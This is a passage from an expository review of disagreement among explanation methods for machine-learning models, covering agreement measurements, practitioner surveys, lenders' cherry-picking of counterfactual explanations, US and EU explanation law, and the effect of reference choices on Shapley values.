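In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had already found low agreement between explanation methods on text. Some researchers had argued that *attention weights*, numbers inside many language models that control how much the model draws on each word, could not be faithful explanations because they ranked words differently from established attribution methods. Neely and colleagues responded by checking whether the established methods agreed with one another.

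They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input) and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences from five datasets, and the researchers explained 500 texts from each. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

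The average τ was 0.27, leaving out comparisons between a SHAP method and the method it builds on. It was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older type of network, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's large language models). Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.11 means two methods order about 55 or 56 of every 100 pairs of words the same way, compared with 50 for random orders.

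Differences in what the methods are meant to calculate can explain only part of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but the average τ between them was 0.28. Neely and colleagues infer only that the two are not interchangeable.

They also argued that low figures may exaggerate the problem, because τ counts every pair of words equally. A few strongly positive or negative words usually settle the sentiment of a review, and the order of the rest hardly matters, so many different rankings might be equally faithful. They therefore advised against grading a method by its agreement with others and recommended diagnostic tests instead. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, suggested having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, which would test plausibility but not faithfulness.

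### Newer measurements in credit and cancer

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model that predicts defaults from 32,581 loan applications. They ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, from a total of 17, whereas two random lists would share about six. The order matched less well, with a τ of 0.43, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18), though with so few features the test could have missed a real similarity. The order matters to a bank that must give a few principal reasons for its decision, because it determines which of the shared features the notice includes.

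Some of the disagreement between methods may be random variation within one of them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after grouping exact numbers into bands. Across repeated runs on the same case, LIME's results typically varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Changing only the random seed altered LIME's rankings more than grouping the numbers did with the seed held fixed. A comparison of LIME with another method therefore also needs to compare LIME's own runs with each other, or it will count run-to-run variation as disagreement between methods.

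In August 2026 Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reported that tools for explaining cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most". The study behind the report supports a milder statement. Da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, applied LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and GradCAM++ to three networks that look for breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. (GradCAM and GradCAM++ build heat maps from a late layer of the network.) Da Silva reduced each heat map to a highlighted area and measured how far the areas A and B from two methods overlapped, using the Dice coefficient:

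Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 0 for areas that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. Average scores ranged from 0.52, between GradCAM and a version of LIME that divides the image into squares, to 0.71, between GradCAM++ and a version of LIME that averages over several ways of dividing it. Da Silva takes the higher values as a sign of convergence. How much agreement they show depends on how much of the image the methods highlighted, since two random areas that each covered half of it would score about 0.5.

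The trade-off in Yesil Science's title is that GradCAM++ came closest to the areas pathologists had marked, while SHAP did best on tests of faithfulness. These results don't measure how much the methods' heat maps overlap.

### Difference without error, and error without difference

All these measures compare explanations with each other but not with the model, so a low score doesn't show which of the two explanations is wrong, or whether either is. In the loan example, neither explanation is wrong. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods make the same technical choices, such as the reference and the way they vary the input.

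High agreement can be just as misleading. In the version of the loan where a short history *or* high utilisation triggers the penalty, the gradient and the one-at-a-time method would get a perfect agreement score, although both miss the penalty. This is a problem for da Silva's argument that overlap between different methods gives confidence that the highlighted tissue drove the decision. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning that an explanation needs further checks, but adds that methods in close agreement "can still be jointly wrong".

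Rank-based measures also ignore how large a difference is. When p, the probability of keeping each factor in the simplified version of LIME, rises from 0.74 to 0.76, history and utilisation overtake delinquency. No attribution moves by more than 0.08, on a score of 9.5, but the rank correlation between the two explanations is only 0.33. Under Krishna and colleagues' threshold, this would count as non-trivial disagreement. It would matter for a notice that can give only one reason, but a developer who wanted a rough picture of the model could ignore it.

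### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and was told to assume that the prediction, a high risk of reoffending, was correct. In 68% of the responses, participants thought that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the cases, so this figure does not estimate how often explanations conflict in ordinary use. According to the main text, they aimed for high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they maximised rank correlation, which would favour agreement.

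When participants saw disagreement, they could rely on one of the explanations or answer "it depends", which they did 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the favourite, with 67% of the choices in the disagreements where it was an option, against 7% for gradient times input. Participants' reasons fell into three main groups:

- A method was better because of its theory, its stability or a more recent paper (33%).
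- An explanation matched the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right methods for data in tables (23%).

Only the intuition group looked at the explanations themselves, and they judged how plausible they seemed. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race and thought this might reflect bias in the data, but had no way to tell whether the network relied on those features.

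Krishna and colleagues also asked participants what they do about disagreement in their own work. The study's most quoted figure is that 86% use ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve it, which is 12 people out of 14. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, 19 of those answered the questions about disagreement, and 14 said they encountered it. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of deciding, and the remaining two would use a measure of quality such as faithfulness. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

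Later surveys suggest the same, although they cover explanation methods in general. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 15 experts, which revealed no clear framework for judging how well a method performs. Some worried that an explanation method replaces one black box with another. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 18 said they chose their method for ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation had been a problem. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution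 that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

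## The view that disagreement defeats the purpose of explaining

Most of the practitioners who told Krishna and colleagues that they encounter disagreement between explanations had no principled way to resolve it. Some critics conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what people want them to do, at least when those giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests.

### From conflicting evidence to no evidence

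The basic argument has four steps:

1. People ask for an explanation because they want evidence about the model, such as whether it relied on income or on gender.
2. Explanations that conflict on that point cannot all support the same conclusion.
3. The person who receives them cannot tell which to trust.
4. That person therefore has a new puzzle, and the original question is still open.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose of explaining for someone who sees all the explanations and knows how the methods work. In the refused loan example, the conflicting lists were both correct, and a developer could use either to decide what to test next. But a refused applicant normally gets one short list from the bank and doesn't know which other lists the bank could have sent.

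The argument is much stronger if the bank picks the list with its own interests in mind. Something is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that the model uses gender. If it does, the bank can choose from ten true explanations of the refusal, four of which mention gender. If it doesn't, none of the true explanations mentions gender.

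A bank that picked an explanation at random would send one that doesn't mention gender 60% of the time if the model used gender, and always if it didn't. Receiving such an explanation should therefore lower the applicant's suspicion that the model used gender from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 37.5%. A bank that avoids mentioning gender whenever it can would send such an explanation either way, so the suspicion should stay at 50% even though the explanation is true.

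### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, made the best-developed case of this kind. They do not object to explanations in what they call cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the same thing. Developers debugging their own model have reason to look for the most informative explanation, as does a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. The context is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, because the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.

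On this view, people want explanations so that they can trust a decision or do something about it, and both require the explanation to be true. Human experts who will have to explain themselves again have an incentive to be truthful, since people may trust them less after a false explanation. A bank may lack this incentive with a refused applicant, who may deal with it only once.

The applicant also can't just demand the true reason. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect all of it. Someone first has to define what counts as a reason, and the definitions differ. The bank can therefore choose among explanations without lying, by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model.

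They illustrated these choices on public datasets. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction of whether a certain person earned more than $50,000 a year. SHAP gave age a large role, while attributions based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, put capital gains first. In the German Credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. In an artificial example with two population groups, switching between comparing a person with their own group and comparing them with everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

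The choice of model is probably the hardest for an outsider to challenge. On a dataset about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had accuracies of 71% and 74% and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient about whom they agreed. On German Credit, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. An examiner would struggle to argue that the bank should have used the other model. (Researchers have also shown that developers can tamper with models or data to make explanations look harmless, but nobody needs to tamper with anything to make these choices.)

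These examples establish that the bank has a lot of room, but not how often it could keep a particular fact out of sight.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner could solve the problem by checking the bank's explanations. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to run cases through the model and see its decisions. But an examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination, for example by comparing decisions across groups on data the examiner chooses, and so doesn't need the bank's explanations.

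This is convincing for properties the examiner already knows to look for, but less so for surprises, such as the word "Posting" that LIME uncovered in the classifier of religious posts, because an examiner has no reason to test for something nobody suspects. However, the examiner could also run LIME. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they consider it important that the examiner designs and runs them, so they mainly object to letting the interested party choose.

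### One refused applicant, eight explanations

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, look more closely at how a provider could choose among explanations. Their example is a refused loan applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. They list the changes that each of nine counterfactual algorithms identified as enough to get the loan approved.

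| Algorithm | Features changed |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE (sparse) | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (prox) | The same four, and age |
| NICE (plaus) | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
| NICE (none) | The same seven, and job status |
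| WIT | All 14, including sex |
| GeCo | No explanation found |

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. That is true here, but four of the features, including sex, appear only because WIT changes every feature. Leaving a feature out is much easier, and that is mostly what a provider with something to hide needs to do. Seven of the eight explanations omit sex, and four omit age.

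The table also contains some bad advice. According to SEDC's explanation, changing the bank account entry is enough to get the loan. CBR's explanation is equally valid, but it adds a change in residence time that the applicant doesn't need.

Besides switching algorithms, a provider can adjust a method's settings or rerun a randomized method until it produces a suitable explanation. DiCE, for example, lets the provider choose which features a counterfactual may change, so a provider who excludes gender will never get a counterfactual that changes it.

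Goethals and colleagues describe several motives besides hiding discrimination. A recruiter could tell rejected candidates that they lacked Python skills and show them an advertisement for a course. A lender could suggest a small change to applicants it likes and tell others to double their income. The model might treat both groups alike, so a test of its decisions would find nothing wrong. These scenarios show that providers have the means and a motive to choose explanations that suit them, but they are not documented cases.

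### Whether an auditor could catch it

In January 2026 some of the same researchers examined whether an outsider could detect such selection. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, first had to define it. The provider has a set of models F, a set of explanation methods 𝒜 and a rule for ranking explanations. For an applicant x, the possible explanations are

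E(x) = {A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ 𝒜}

where A_f(x) is what method A gives for model f. A provider who reports any explanation other than the top-ranked one in this set is cherry-picking.

In their fictional example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years, applies again and succeeds. Bob knew that she would also have got the first loan if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have told her that.

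Bob was careless, because he could have looked at the explanations first and announced a rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. One counterfactual changes two things, making her a man who earns €28,000, and another changes three, making her a 31-year-old woman who earns €26,000 and has a permanent job. A rule that prefers the fewest changes favours the first. But a rule that rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures the straight-line distance favours the second, which has the smaller distance, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are respectable, and someone who sees only the chosen counterfactual can't tell whether the provider picked the rule to suit it.

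They then simulated an audit on census data. The provider ran DiCE with ten different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) and avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and could reproduce all the candidates. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that this was untrue. When the provider instead claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no evidence of deception in the first ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss the deception about 40% of the time.

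Detection is harder if the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restriction rules out some short explanations, but in 25 of the pairs the restricted run's explanations were shorter on average. This happened because this version of DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a restricted search can find a short one sooner. A large number of runs might still reveal a difference, but an auditor has only the explanations that the provider issued.

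Detection is nearly impossible for people who have only the explanations, such as refused applicants who pool their letters. Simple models are an exception. If a bank claims to use a linear formula without interactions, but its letters imply that a high income helps women and hurts men, the claim must be false, because such a formula cannot give income opposite effects for the two groups.

The experiments used one dataset and a method with an unusual amount of randomness, so other methods may leave less room. An auditor who can run the model can avoid this problem and test for the effect of gender by changing "female" to "male" in Alice's application and looking at the decision. The difficulty of detection matters most for people who can't run the model, including nearly all applicants.

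### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly placed the duty to explain on the party with an interest in the outcome. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes behind this duty, which Regulation B implements. Lenders who must state their reasons should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their applications or correct errors. Both purposes fail if the lender can choose harmless reasons.

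In its official interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason. That seems to prohibit cherry-picking, but it assumes that there is a fact about which reasons were the principal ones.

The interpretation gives two examples of how to find the main reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can conflict. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 15 for utilisation, while people who narrowly passed average 30 and 20, and all applicants average 22 and 25. By the first method, credit history is the main reason, with a gap of 10 points against 5. By the second,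 it is utilisation, with a gap of 10 against 2. A lender could apparently use either method.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular clarifying that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The bureau withdrew this and a related circular in 2025, along with much other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation did not change, so the duty remains.

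The removal of the "effects test" from Regulation B in 2026 may matter more. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB issued the final rule removing the test on 22 April, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, and the rule takes effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The duty to send notices and the ban on treating people differently because of, say, their sex both remain.

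A claim based on effects relies on statistics about the lender's decisions, so it doesn't depend on the reasons the lender chose to give. Without such claims, applicants who suspect discrimination have to rely more on evidence of why the lender refused them, and often the only evidence they have of that is the notice. When the rule came out, it was unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

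In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unsettled whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, and that the EU Court of Justice would have to decide. The Court largely did so on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be.

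That last suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, and the ruling doesn't specify who chooses which differences to report. A company could tell Alice about her income and say nothing about her gender. However, the Court also ruled that a company claiming its methods are trade secrets must at least submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

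The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the role a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't specify an explanation method either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new date for uses such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027, and applicants probably can't make much use of the right before then.

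### An error somewhere

The GDPR also gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and an explanation is supposed to help them do it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (May 2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that the usual explanations are poor evidence for this purpose. Their argument would apply even if every method gave the same explanation and the bank were honest.

They call a decision correct if it follows from the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept and the true probability that someone with the applicant's features will repay. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to a rejected applicant. If two people that similar should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. The applicant has shown that the model is wrong about some similar case, as most models are, but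 not that the rejection was wrong.

Other methods have the same weakness. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If it is, the model's probability estimate must be wrong for some similar applications, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. *Anchors*, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost never changes, can reveal a rule that no sensible lender would accept, but this again proves only that the model decides some similar case wrongly. Intuitions about what is absurd are also sometimes mistaken. A very high income, for instance, may go with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

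Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. The most obvious is an error in the data. If the bank's record is wrong and the model would have approved the corrected application, the bank has no grounds for the refusal. Another is relevant information that the model never considered. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, for example, the student could produce earlier drafts.

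The remaining kind comes from the Rashomon effect. Suppose that the bank could have trained 100 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and that 30 of them would have approved the loan. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. So a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

P(error) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

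A bank that has no good reason to prefer its own model to the other 99 would have trouble defending the refusal as the only reasonable decision. (It could reply that 30% is a lower bound on the risk of error and doesn't make the refusal more likely wrong than right.)

To use such evidence, applicants would need to see their data, test corrected values on the model, submit further information and learn how much comparable models agree about them. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people these rights already. They acknowledge that banks may object to the cost and to exposing their models.

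Their argument has two limits. First, it concerns decisions based on a wrong estimate of risk and deliberately leaves discrimination aside. If changing only Alice's gender would have got her the loan, that is evidence about her own case and not just about the neighbourhood, whatever her true risk of default. Second, an explanation can lead someone to the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, such as the clerical mistake about utilisation in the loan example. But this works only if the notice mentions utilisation, which again depends on who chooses the reasons.

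### Fixing the method in advance

One reply is to take the choice away from the bank. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with independent audits and a say for the people affected. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their methods and settings. Hinns and colleagues would have providers commit to their random seeds beforehand and set any search limit in steps, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. They prefer such rules to detection afterward because an auditor who reproduces an explanation still doesn't know how many others the provider tried and discarded.

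A fixed method for choosing which explanation to report would answer much of the argument from selection. If the rule is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, and in Alice's case that counterfactual is about gender, Bob must report it. An explanation that doesn't mention gender would then be some evidence that gender didn't matter, because Bob could no longer choose an explanation that leaves it out.

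A rule that adopted the Shapley-value procedure researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for US notices, for example, would have to specify how to combine related features into factors that a notice can name. It would also have to specify which approved profile to use as the reference, since the proposal allows several. The researchers illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature, whereas Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the threshold, since the applicant wants to know what was missing for approval.

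Even that may not settle the matter, because Shapley values depend on the reference used for comparison. In the loan example, they point to delinquency and inquiries when the reference has none of the four factors. They point to short history and high utilisation when the reference is a customer the bank barely approved despite delinquency and inquiries.

A regulator could also specify the reference, but would then have to decide whether a notice should divide responsibility for the score, as Shapley values do, or point people to the correction that would help them most. Shanklin and colleagues find no basis in Regulation B for choosing between these aims.

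The bank would also still choose its model. It could train several that predict equally well, run the official method on each, and keep the one whose explanations suit the bank best. All the notices would follow the rules. An examiner would have little basis for saying the bank should have picked a different model, as Bordt and colleagues observe of such choices in general.

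## The view that disagreeing explanations answer different questions

Bordt and colleagues argue that because there is no single true reason, a bank can choose whichever reason suits it. Other researchers start from the same fact but draw a milder conclusion. Two methods that calculate different quantities can give different results without contradicting each other, just as a person's height and weight can differ. In the loan example, an applicant could sensibly ask for either notice. The one that named history and utilisation listed the factors whose correction would lower the score most. The one that named delinquency and inquiries listed the factors with the largest average share in the gap between the applicant and an ideal customer.

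### Eight methods, one recipe

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They showed that eight common methods all do what LIME does openly, which is to replace the model around one case with a simple linear formula. In each method, a program creates variants of the case and looks for the formula g that minimises the average loss, or misfit, between g and the model s over those variants. The weights in g are the explanation. There are two kinds of loss:

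squared error = (s(variant) − g(variant))²

gradient matching = ‖∇s(variant) − ∇g(variant)‖²

The formula has to reproduce the model's outputs under squared error and its slopes under gradient matching. The methods therefore differ only in their loss and their neighbourhood (the set of variants).

| Method | How the variants arise | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
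| SmoothGrad | Add noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous features) | Add noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scale all features by one factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scale all features by one factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Switch features off, favouring variants close to the case | Outputs |
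| KernelSHAP | Switch features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

DeepLIFT, GradCAM and GradCAM++ do not fit the recipe, so this account doesn't cover every disagreement that researchers have measured.

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the loan, d is 1 point, because every formula with a constant and one number per factor is off by at least 1 point on at least one of the 16 combinations.

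The two notices illustrate the theorem. The one-at-a-time numbers, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), are exact for any single correction, but subtracting all four from the applicant's 9.5 gives an ideal customer a score of −4 instead of 0. The Shapley values, (2, 2, 3, 2.5), produce the correct score of 0 for the ideal customer. But they imply that correcting only the short history would lower the score only to 7.5 and the bank would refuse again. In fact, the score would fall to 5.5 and the bank would approve the loan. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

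To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose a rule that if the model is a linear formula, the method should return that formula. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME follow this rule. The other five methods instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For yes-or-no features, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several separate values, such as a count of late payments. Switching such a feature between its actual value and 0 can miss any effect in between, for example when the effect is wave-shaped and is zero at both ends.

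They also tested explanations of a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed, since altering unimportant features should make little difference. The methods that scale features or switch them off did best when the features were replaced with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. Each group therefore did best when the test altered features in a way that resembled its own neighbourhood.

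### Rates, contributions and the zero point

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduced the disagreement on the COMPAS data and argued that it is "mainly caused by different baselines". "Baseline" is another word for reference.

In one example, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averages 2. For a person whose X₂ is also 2, a network that has learned the formula perfectly has a gradient of 1 for X₂, since the outcome rises by 1 for every unit. Gradient times input gives 2, which is X₂'s contribution compared with a value of 0. Integrated Gradients with the average person as its reference gives 0, because this person's X₂ is average. All three numbers are correct, yet X₂ could come near the top of one ranking and last in another.

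Koenen and Wright ran three simulations in which they knew the true effect of every feature. In the first, the outcome was the sum of 12 separate effects of equal strength. They trained networks on such data 200 times and checked, for each feature, whether its attributions rose and fell with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Plain gradients failed this test, and their correlations were sometimes negative. Methods that compare with 0 did well only if the researchers had first rescaled the data so that 0 was the average. Without rescaling, they did worse, especially for curved effects, but methods that let the user choose the reference did well again when it was set to the average. With suitable scaling, most methods agreed.

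The second simulation mixed weak, medium and strong effects. Methods with an adjustable reference and those based on Shapley values tracked the true contributions at all three strengths, and the Shapley-based ones were generally better for weak and medium effects. In the third simulation, only 10 of 20 features mattered, and each method had to rank those 10 highest. Plain gradients, which had failed at measuring contributions, did this almost perfectly for linear effects. A method can therefore be excellent at identifying which features matter even if it is poor at measuring how much each one contributed.

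This is good evidence that scaling and reference cause some disagreement, but "mainly" is too strong. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations contained no interactions or correlated features. The two loan notices use the same reference and disagree because of an interaction. Koenen and Wright's measure is also lenient, because attributions of X₂ and of X₂ − 2 correlate perfectly across people but can put X₂ in very different positions in one person's ranking, which Krishna and colleagues measured.

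For a linear model, Han and colleagues want a method to return each feature's weight, whereas Koenen and Wright want the weight multiplied by the feature's value. Either is reasonable, depending on whether one wants to know how much the output changes per unit of the feature or how much the feature contributes to the output.

### Compared with whom?

Philosophers noticed long before explainable AI that "why?" can be several questions at once. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen analysed a why-question as having a contrast (why this and not that?) and a standard of relevance, which determines what sort of answer counts. People with different contrasts in mind can receive different true explanations of the same event. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses the related finding that people explain things to each other by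 contrast. It cites a review by Miller, who credits the insight to a 1990 work by the philosopher Peter Lipton (who did not write *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

In feature attribution, the contrast is between the input and a reference. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately, rather than leave it as a hidden setting in the software. For example, a student who asks why a program gave their essay a B+ probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted.

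The loan formula, s = 4hu + 3d + 2.5q, shows how much the choice of reference matters. Suppose that half of all applicants have a short history, half have a delinquency, a fifth have recent inquiries, and high utilisation is rare enough to treat as absent. For the same refused applicant, who has all four factors, the table gives Shapley values against four references.

| Compared with | h | u | d | q | Main reasons |
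|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong customer with none of the factors (score 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| All applicants (average score 2) | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | High utilisation, inquiries |
| A barely approved customer with a delinquency and inquiries (score 5.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Short history, high utilisation |
| A barely approved customer who also has a short history (score 5.5) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | High utilisation |

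The first row explains why the applicant falls short of excellent, and the second explains why the applicant is riskier than usual. The last two rows both explain what separates the applicant from someone who was barely approved, but they differ because customers can reach the same score in different ways.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same thing in a simulation of credit records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of the available credit. Delinquency was the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the largest factor when the comparison group was people who had passed with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

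The explanations differed less for a real loan model. Merrick and Taly explained why a borrower with a high income had received a risk score of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, those three features contributed 0.02 to 0.03 each, but recently opened accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, so a notice with only one reason would have been the same in both cases.

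Averaging over many references can also hide effects that cancel out. In one example, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The time of day was the largest factor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by the Wells Fargo researchers who proposed Shapley values for US notices, describes the reference points a lender could use but leaves the choice open. A common practice is to use values at or near the most favourable ones, but Nair and colleagues find a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The nearest point on the approval boundary would be best for the applicant, since it shows the smallest change sufficient for approval,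 or the smallest such change in features the applicant can control. But the boundary is itself an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain to customers why each has a different reference point.

US law largely leaves the choice of comparison to lenders. When explaining a credit denial, they may compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. The official interpretation of Regulation B also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

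### What it means to leave a feature out

To find out what the model would do without knowing an applicant's income, a program has to fill in other incomes. It can draw them from everybody in the data, which breaks the correlation between income and, say, education, or only from people who share the applicant's other features, which preserves the correlation. The two methods give the same Shapley values if the features are independent, but otherwise the values can differ greatly.

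Merrick and Taly use a model that recommends movers for hire. It gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, regardless of whether they are good at lifting. In the data, 50% of the candidates are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not, so the average score is 0.9. For a man who is a good lifter, the attributions to the two features must add up to 0.1, the difference between his score and the average.

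If the program breaks the correlation between sex and lifting, being male gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0. If it keeps the correlation, each gets 0.05. All the good lifters in the data are men, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, and learning their sex then adds nothing. If sex comes first, it adds 0.1 and lifting adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders. An auditor who saw the equal values might conclude that the model weighs sex and lifting ability equally.

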